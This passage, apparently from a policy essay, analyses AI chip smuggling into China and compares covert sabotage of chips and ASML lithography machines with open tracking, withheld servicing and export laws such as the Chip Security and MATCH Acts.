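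The disclosure did most of its visible damage in Switzerland, whose neutrality had helped to sell the machines. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had later benefited from the arrangement. The government did not learn of the arrangement until late 2019, SecurityWeek reports, but the inquiry held the government partly responsible because the firm had exported "vulnerable" machines for years. Swiss Parliament (2020) also criticised the intelligence service for playing down the affair instead of clarifying its legal position. But Philippe Bauer, a member of the inquiry, told reporters that the intercepted messages had helped the country, notably when Libya was holding Swiss hostages, according to Swissinfo.

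The Swiss authorities also suspended the export licences of the companies that had taken over Crypto AG's business. One of them, Crypto International, had bought the foreign sales operation in 2018, and its Swedish owner said he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement. In 2020 the company announced that it would lay off most of its Swiss staff.

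## Smuggled AI chips: covert tampering compared with open tracking

No public evidence shows that the United States has altered AI chips to make them fail or give wrong answers. The Chinese regulator that questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025 never produced a tampered chip, and nobody has produced one publicly since. American agencies have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but these leave the chips working. Agencies could have tampered with chips without the public knowing, since Operation Intering stayed out of the press for about 40 years. Zach Dorfman told Lux Capital that supply-chain sabotage "probably exists at a much greater scale than we're aware", though he was talking about North Korean missiles.

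Public debate about smuggled chips is almost entirely about tracking, licences and prosecution. The case for tampering with the chips, and much of the case against it, is therefore inferred from older operations and from what investigators have learned about the trade. The closest thing to open advocacy is a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction. Its supporters expect states to sabotage rival AI projects that threaten to get too far ahead, and think the prospect of sabotage would slow a race. But a threat deters only rivals who know about it, and an altered chip does the most harm when its buyer suspects nothing.

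### The size of the trade

The research group Epoch AI counts smuggled chips in H100-equivalents because newer models are faster than the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

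Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumed that they detect about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. CNAS had earlier found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

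These are the largest cases in Epoch AI's list of allegations:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value before resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | about $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | $250 million |
| All listed diversion cases | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | not given |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power allegedly smuggled. Either a few big channels carry most of the trade, or investigators mostly notice the big ones.

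The case involving Supermicro, an American server maker, became public on 19 March 2026, when a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment. Fortune (2026) names the defendants as Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, who ran Supermicro's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside fixer. According to Converge Digest, prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone, and that the defendants hid this with false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes surveillance footage of a man in a South-East Asian warehouse using a hair dryer to loosen a serial-number sticker and move it to a dummy server, which had never been switched on and was meant for the auditors. The real servers had already gone to China in unmarked boxes.

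Supermicro is not a defendant, and it put Liaw and Chang on leave. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) stresses that the government has yet to prove its allegations. But smugglers had reportedly used this kind of trick before. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites a December 2024 investigation which found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

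Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none did. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025, and that both countries are still investigating. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Megaspeed says it obeys export-control law and will co-operate.

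Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centres, has also seized servers. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that on 15 October customs officers at the country's main airport found 30 servers declared as electric components. They had seized 72 in June and suspect the same syndicate was behind both shipments. At the October shipment's price per server, the 102 servers were worth about $41 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap is mostly smuggled chips, the 2026 seizures amount to little more than 1 per cent of it.

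Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 the company said the diversion uncovered by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with what China already has. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that on 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

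### What a false chip supplier could achieve

Leakage on this scale is the best argument for sabotage. The United States bars sales to China of Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. Yet Epoch AI cites a 2025 investigation that described one Blackwell chip, the B200, as widely available on the Chinese black market and the most sought-after chip there. A false supplier who delivers a working B200 helps the buyer little if the buyer could easily have bought one elsewhere.

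Suppose a false supplier sells 10,000 Blackwell chips in a year and alters half of them. Customers who could have found 8,000 working chips elsewhere end up with 5,000, which is 3,000 fewer. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, so an operation this size, as large as the Aperia case, would have cut that year's smuggled supply by about 1 per cent. To cut it by a tenth in the same proportions, the supplier would have to sell about 93,000 chips, more than the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted, and about 47,000 of them would work.

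The same operation would help the customers if enforcement were succeeding. If arrests and licence rules had left only 3,000 working chips within their reach, the false supplier's 5,000 would put them 2,000 ahead. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several big smuggling operations may already have reduced the flow of smuggled chips.

A false supplier of the less advanced chips that Washington has licensed for sale to China, such as the H200, would also have to track Chinese policy. Supplying a working H200 gives Chinese buyers little while Beijing admits licensed ones, because they can get the same chip legally, but it gives them more when Beijing holds licensed shipments in Hong Kong.

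Agents who find a smuggled shipment can also seize it. The buyer then knows at once and can reorder, but he gets none of the chips, whereas a false supplier probably has to send him some that work.

### What the owner of a cluster would notice

Counting chips may understate the damage, because training a large AI model ties thousands of them together in a cluster, and one crash can stop the whole job. But operators of large clusters expect crashes. Their software saves the work at intervals, and after a crash they remove the bad machine and restart from the last save. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 220 of these interruptions. Meta still got useful training done more than 90 per cent of the time.

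At that rate, a buyer with 10,000 H100s would expect about 134 chip and memory faults in 54 days, give or take about 12 by chance. He probably couldn't tell if tampering added another 13, but that few would hardly slow him down. He would almost certainly notice if tampering doubled the number. Each crash would also help his engineers identify the chip that caused it, so they would gradually remove the altered ones.

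Smuggled chips probably fail more often than Meta's did. According to The Straits Times, The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had developed a model using thousands of chips that suppliers dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Chips moved this way may arrive damaged, which would give a saboteur an innocent explanation for some failures. But people who take servers apart and rebuild them get a close look at the parts, and large buyers can run demanding tests on every machine before using it.

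A chip can also give a wrong answer without crashing. Engineers call this a silent data error, and it happens even in chips that nobody has tampered with. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to such errors. Engineers look for them by running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the results, or by watching for sudden changes in a model's performance during training. These checks would easily catch frequent errors but might miss occasional ones. Training can absorb many small errors, though, so the saboteur could not be sure that the occasional ones did any harm.

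Such an operation would also be hard to keep secret. Danny Crichton suggested in the Lux Capital interview that the internet and independent researchers have made such secrets harder to keep than in the 1980s. If the agency needed the chipmaker's help, it would also have to trust the company's staff. According to The Korea Times, US officials suspect links between Chinese intelligence and a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Huang. If they are right, a secret shared with Nvidia's management might have reached Beijing.

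### Who else would get the altered chips

Selling chips under US export controls is not illegal in China, and Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors. One of the largest orders on its list, worth $120 million, came from a maker of electrical appliances. An agency that sold altered chips to a broker could not choose which of his customers received them, so they might go to an appliance maker instead of a military laboratory.

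Altered chips might also never reach China. If an agency had tampered with everything Megaspeed bought, up to 63 per cent of the altered chips would have ended up in the data centres where Nvidia later found them. Chinese companies may have rented some of those chips, but anyone else could have rented them too. Customers who rent chips don't know who bought them or how they reached the data centre, and may use them for medical research or to check for fraud. A crash would only delay these customers, but a silent error could lead them to act on a false result.

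An agency could avoid much of this by altering only a shipment it had followed to a known buyer, but it would reach far fewer chips that way. It would also need reliable information about where chips go, which open tracking is meant to supply.

### Trackers in the boxes

Hidden trackers fall between secret tampering and open tracking. The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, says that American authorities put trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China, usually hiding them in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. The Commerce Department is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. Dell said it knew of no such programme,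 and Nvidia said it puts no secret trackers in its products.

American investigators have used trackers for decades, on aircraft parts for example. Reuters' sources explained that a tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse and provide evidence for a prosecution, so the government has less need to recruit a false supplier. But the buyer has working chips until somebody intervenes. Resellers have also found some of the trackers. One person told Reuters they had seen pictures and videos of trackers being removed from Dell and Supermicro servers. Smugglers are evidently looking inside the servers, so they might also discover altered hardware.

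### Checking where a chip is

Satellite positioning would be a poor basis for open location verification because the racks and buildings around data-centre chips block radio signals, as a comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) points out. A check over the internet avoids this problem. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times how long it takes to answer with a code that only that chip can produce.

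A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, within 10 milliseconds, the message and the reply have covered at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, could not answer in time. Delaying the reply only makes a chip seem farther away. This would be a good check on dummy servers, because a dummy with a real server's sticker can't send the missing chip's reply.

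The Chip Security Act would require some such check, but according to Infobae, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, it would also accept inspections and sworn statements from companies. The Supermicro defendants allegedly staged inspections and forged records, so a law that relied on inspections and company statements might not have stopped them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that checking by signal was also the cheapest option. The Commerce Department's choice of method will probably matter more than the wording of the act.

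The Chip Security Act is close to passing. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, along with a requirement that chipmakers report credible signs of diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this year's when she wrote. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

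Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could certainly meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

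In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and it confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use the software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the software would catch a customer who tries to cheat.

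### Evasion, privacy and security

A smuggler could keep his chips off the internet to stop them from responding. He might also try to extract a chip's secret code and have another machine respond in its place, though this would be much harder than moving a sticker. Nvidia's tool is easier to evade, because a dishonest owner might simply stop running the software. But when a chip stops responding, inspectors have a reason to visit, and a supplier can refuse to sell more to a customer who cannot show them the chip. In the Megaspeed case, losing contact with tens of thousands of chips would have raised the alarm. None of these measures would help much with the chips already in China.

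The privacy objection is strongest for customers outside China. Regular checks would give the chipmaker, and probably the US government, a record of where foreign companies and public bodies keep their most powerful computers, which even an ally might dislike. The checks could reveal less if they confirmed only that a chip was in a permitted country, but that would be less useful to investigators.

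Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies less to location checks than to a kill switch. A hacker who broke into a system that only reports location might learn where chips are or make honest customers look like smugglers, but could not use it to turn off a hospital's machines. The Chip Security Act gives nobody the power to disable a diverted chip. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Nvidia's objection would apply fully to that law, because a fault in the licensing system could stop honest customers' chips.

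Some supporters of built-in controls want more than tracking. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook points out that export controls don't limit what a smuggled chip can do. It proposes giving companies easier access to some markets if they build safeguards into their products, though not to China or Russia, where users might get around the safeguards. A disclosed safeguard on a smuggled chip could do some of what a saboteur wants without deceiving the buyer.

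### Chips that stay abroad

Neither tampering with smuggled hardware nor checking the location of chips would stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. An engineer in Shenzhen can use a chip there remotely while it stays at the location approved in its export licence.

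On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers will need a licence if they know that controlled chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Existing operators have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements.

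The rule depends heavily on paperwork. Suppliers have to check how a data centre vets its customers and who owns those customers, and treat missing information as a warning sign. A front company with false ownership records could still rent chips as well as buy them. But renting is easier to reverse, because a data centre can cut off a customer it has misjudged, while nobody can recall a server that has reached China.

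Lawyers also doubt that the department has the authority to do all this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to export regulations, and had asked Congress to extend its powers. The department now maintains that its ban has covered such rentals since 2023, which will surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the department lost in court, the gap would reopen unless Congress acted, and if it won, some of the Chinese companies that now rent chips might turn to smugglers instead.

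### Prosecution, and why tampering gets in its way

Prosecutors can take chips or sellers out of the trade without supplying any equipment. Arnold & Porter (2025) describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which the Justice Department charged members of a network that had allegedly smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and related goods, using front buyers, American warehouses and false labels. In a second case, in March 2026, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong resident of planning to send servers to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the suspects had failed its checks and received no chips from it.

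The courts act slowly, however, and cannot reach everyone. Prosecutors date the Supermicro purchases to 2024 and 2025 but did not bring charges until March 2026, and Chang is still a fugitive. The Commerce Department can act sooner by stopping deliveries. According to Epoch AI, it put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. The Senate has also passed a bill to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

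A secret sabotage operation would conflict with these efforts. An agent posing as a smuggler to supply sabotaged chips would look like any other smuggler to customs officers, journalists and paid informants, and the better they did their jobs, the sooner they would expose him. The agency behind him would have to tell investigators to leave him alone, which would reveal the operation to more people and might also protect his partners' genuine smuggling.

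Sceptics of export controls would object to both tampering and tracking, because either gives China a reason to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief argues that American controls gained time but encouraged Chinese companies to find ways to work with less hardware. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, said in September that its next AI chip would be ready early in 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. But Huawei still lags behind Nvidia, and Chinese companies have to use more chips and electricity to make up the difference.

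Another weakness of open tracking is that it depends on foreign co-operation, which tampering would make harder to get. It relies on data centres in Malaysia to run Nvidia's tracking software, and on Malaysian customs officers to search for American chips under permit rules that their government introduced after pressure from Washington. If an altered chip turned up in Johor, the data centres would have reason to fear the software, and the government would find it harder to justify the searches.

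## Chipmaking tools: faulty machines compared with withheld service

A machine that prints chips can add hundreds of thousands of chips a year to China's supply, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one. An altered machine can also spoil a share of the chips it prints, which makes chipmaking tools as tempting a target for sabotage now as they were for the FBI in Operation Intering.

Faults in precision tools are also unusually easy to deny, as Danny Crichton argued in the Lux Capital interview. Someone who buys a phone can switch it on and see whether it works, but if an unfamiliar tool is out by a couple of microns (thousandths of a millimetre), the buyer may blame himself.

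That argument applies to a Soviet-bloc factory that had bought an unfamiliar machine from a smuggler and could not call the manufacturer for help. But Chinese factories bought most of their machines legally, and the manufacturers still send engineers to maintain them.

### What China has

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which print the finest patterns, cost $150 million to $400 million each and contain more than 100,000 parts. The Netherlands has barred their sale to China since 2019. Older DUV machines use light with a longer wavelength, and the best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, ASML accounts for 90 per cent of immersion machines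 shipped. Existing controls keep the most advanced immersion machines out of China but ban the others only for particular companies, as CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) explains.

Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. In 2024 they took 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines, about 90 by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. It has since fallen, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its total sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking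 Tools*).

Chinese chipmakers have got more out of these machines than American officials expected. They print a single layer in two, three or four exposures, a method called multi-patterning, to make features too fine for one exposure. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was selling chips of the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 without any EUV machine. The method is slow and wasteful. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. The American Enterprise Institute gives a figure as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process, and says the process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent from TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks the Chinese companies cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

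China is also trying to build its own machines. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team led by former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. CNAS notes that the prototype reportedly won't be commercially viable before 2030, and that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had asked ASML's executives whether one of its EUV machines might already have reached China. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* quotes the company's reply that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. A customer elsewhere could still have passed one on. But an advanced EUV machine weighs 180 tonnes, is as large as a school bus and needs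 continual maintenance by ASML's staff, so it would be hard to move unnoticed and harder to run. The suspicion remains unproven, and Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* reports that the Commerce Department did not say whether it had evidence.

### Would a small error still look innocent?

ASML's engineers install and maintain its machines. They know how a working machine behaves, so they would be hard to persuade that a persistent fault came from the customer's electricity supply.

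After printing an important layer, the customer's factory also checks sample wafers for line width and alignment with the layer beneath. If the result is bad, engineers can usually wash off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again before cutting into the silicon. The error Crichton described, a couple of microns, was about as large as the features on a chip of the early 1980s. A modern factory has to align its layers to within a few nanometres, roughly a thousandth of that, and has instruments that can measure errors that small.

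Multi-patterning makes small errors more damaging because the machine exposes each wafer many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wafer needs 36 critical exposures and each one spoils 2.5 per cent of the chips. About 40 per cent survive, close to the yield that insiders report. If an altered machine spoils 3 per cent at each exposure, about 33 per cent survive, so the factory loses a sixth of its good chips. A manager who already throws away most of his output might well blame the loss on the difficulty of the process.

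But he can compare it with other machines of the same kind. If a wafer holds 60 chips, the sound machines yield about 24 good ones and the altered machine about 20. Even if the count normally varies by five or so from wafer to wafer, a hundred wafers from each would show that the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. A modern immersion machine can expose a hundred wafers in under half an hour. The factory might wait months for the finished chips, but it would then know which machine to examine.

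The deniability argument still holds for an isolated machine. If an EUV machine had been smuggled into China, its owners could not call ASML or compare it with a second machine. They could blame a failure on the journey, missing spare parts or their own inexperience. But EUV machines are also the ones China most lacks, so they would be the riskiest for a saboteur to supply.

### What one machine is worth, and what a fleet is worth

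An engineer who wants to copy an EUV machine could learn almost as much from a sabotaged one as from a working one, because nearly all of its 100,000 parts would be genuine. He would still have to work out how to make those parts, including extremely precise mirrors, which he could not learn from a finished machine. But a team with a struggling prototype could compare it with ASML's machine part by part, and might save years. By contrast, Chinese engineers already have hundreds of DUV machines to study, so they would learn little more from another working one, and sabotaging it would keep little knowledge from them.

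China may have more immersion machines than it needs to make AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that a typical one in China could make up to 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped. Suppose it manages 60 per cent of that, each wafer needs 100 exposures and holds 60 large AI chips, and 40 per cent of those chips work. One machine could then print about 346,000 working chips a year, and five could print the 1.6 million that Huawei is aiming for in 2026. A real factory also prints phone chips and loses time in ways not counted here. But even if ten times as many machines were needed, that would be about 50 of China's 340 or more.

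Covert faults in new machines seem minor compared with the output of such a fleet. If a false supplier sent ten immersion machines and each lost a sixth of its output, the sabotage would remove less than two machines' worth of production. A buyer who could not have found those ten elsewhere would still gain the output of more than eight. To do serious damage, a saboteur would have to reach the machines already in China through the parts, software and engineers that keep them running, which the companies that supply them can also stop supplying.

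### Withholding service

The case for stopping service is that it affects the buyer's whole fleet and gives the buyer nothing. CNAS cites an industry expert who says that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, and argues that a cut-off would significantly degrade China's immersion machines within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields at Chinese factories would fall after 12 to 18 months. It adds that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, which makes a ban on new sales less effective and a ban on service more important.

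Nobody outside the industry can check these estimates, but the loss of American servicing offers a partial test. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies still are. SMIC has kept making advanced chips without American servicing. Lithography machines are probably harder to maintain than the etching, deposition and measuring tools the American companies make, so losing ASML's servicing could hurt more. Still, SMIC's record is a reason to doubt that a cut-off would close its factories.

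Chinese companies could also choose which machines to keep running. They could strip some for parts and send their best engineers to those that print AI chips. If withheld service cut the fleet's output by a third, the remaining output would still equal that of more than 200 machines, several times what Huawei's target seems to require. CNAS expects the maintenance work to slow China's development of its own machines, because the country has few high-end lithography engineers and those who keep old ASML machines running are unavailable to develop Chinese ones.

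The main objection to withholding service is that unsupported machines may be taken apart. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous veteran of the lithography industry, told Hindustan Times that if ASML had to leave, its machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and extract their data. It would gain less from the basic design, which Chinese engineers have had years to study, than from the repair skills and operating data that ASML's staff have built up. Governments might also lose information about these factories, since maintenance engineers are among the few foreigners who see inside them.

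Withheld service has a large advantage over a hidden fault because a government can reverse it. Washington and The Hague could restore maintenance in exchange for a concession from Beijing, or cut off one factory while continuing to service another. A saboteur can't offer to remove a fault without admitting that he put it there. But a customer who knows that service will stop can stock up on spare parts, while the victim of a hidden fault loses time looking for the cause.

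### Switching machines off from a distance

A faster method may exist for some machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so. As described, this is a kill switch that the machines' owner, TSMC, knows about and would want used, because it has no interest in keeping its factories running for an invader.

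A Chinese owner would want to prevent a remote shutdown, and could try to do so by keeping the machines off outside networks. The reports also concerned EUV machines, so they do not establish that ASML can switch off a DUV machine in Shanghai. Even if it could, it could do so only once. Chinese buyers would then stop trusting any foreign machine they could do without, and every other customer would wonder which government might order the next shutdown.

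The 2024 reports do not seem to have deterred Chinese companies, given how many immersion machines they bought that year. They may have bought early because they expected tighter controls, but the lack of a Chinese equivalent also mattered. Chinese buyers of AI chips at least had Huawei as an alternative.

### The MATCH Act

The American proposal for withholding tools and service is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban the export of immersion machines to anyone in China. It also names five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) and would require licences, which officials would normally refuse, for equipment, spare parts and technical support going to any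 of their factories. The licence requirement would cover subsidiaries formed later under new names, which officials now have to assess one by one.

The bill gives the administration 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching rules, with a possible extension of 90 days. If the allies do not adopt them, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to the allies' machines. It could do this because the United States claims legal authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML depends on such technology, including light sources from Cymer in California. Under CoCom, by contrast, members restricted only what they all agreed to restrict.

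On 3 December 2026 the bill received the last approval it needed to join the annual defence package, along with the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that negotiators had softened one provision, so that ASML and other foreign toolmakers could service restricted machines with American permission instead of being forbidden outright. The change may matter little if officials refuse most applications. The Dutch government rejected the compromise the next day and said it would consider how to resist enforcement if the bill passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Congress had yet to vote on the package.

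The Dutch object first to the principle. Their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany also has an industrial interest, because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The French minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*).

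ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, IO+ reports. If ASML obeyed Washington, it could also face Chinese penalties for complying with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead, so some of the lost revenue would come out of developing the technology that the bill is meant to protect.

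Dassen also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own tools. CNAS replies that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and would continue whatever the Americans did. Both claims may be true, because Beijing can be committed to self-sufficiency and still have trouble making Chinese companies buy inferior domestic machines. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Controls tightened during those years, but Chinese subsidies and experience also grew, so the estimate does not show how much of the rise the controls caused.

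### Consent or deception

An American agency that wanted to tamper with ASML's machines would have to get the company's help or deceive it. The same is true of Japan's Nikon, which also makes immersion machines, and Tokyo Electron, which makes other chipmaking tools.

Deceiving ASML would be difficult and probably futile. The agency might alter a component made in the United States, but ASML's engineers test the finished machine, install it and answer the customer's complaints. They would treat the fault as a defect and try to repair it, unknowingly undoing the sabotage if they succeeded. If they recognised the fault as tampering, the Dutch government would learn that its closest ally had sabotaged the country's most important company.

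Consent would solve the technical problem but create others. A government that publicly rejects open American rules on servicing might still agree to something in secret, to avoid an argument over sovereignty. The Dutch have yielded quietly before. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that opposes the MATCH Act, says that during Trump's first term American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment about an EUV machine bound for a Chinese customer. The export licence lapsed and the machine never left. But the Dutch only had to let a licence lapse, whereas tampering would require ASML to deceive a customer that provides a fifth of its sales.

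ASML's employees would face the most immediate risk. They work inside Chinese factories, and if engineers there found a deliberate fault, the police would first investigate whoever had last serviced the machine. Not knowing about the sabotage would not protect that employee, just as ignorance did not protect Hans Bühler, the Crypto AG salesman arrested in Iran. ASML could protect its staff by warning them, but it employs local people in China, and anyone it told could reveal the sabotage.

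The allies' own citizens might also receive the faulty chips. China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. An agency could not be sure that an altered machine would stay on an AI chip production line. If the factory moved it to another line, chips that barely passed inspection could end up in cars on Dutch and Japanese roads. A Dutch minister who approved the operation could not warn the carmakers without exposing it.
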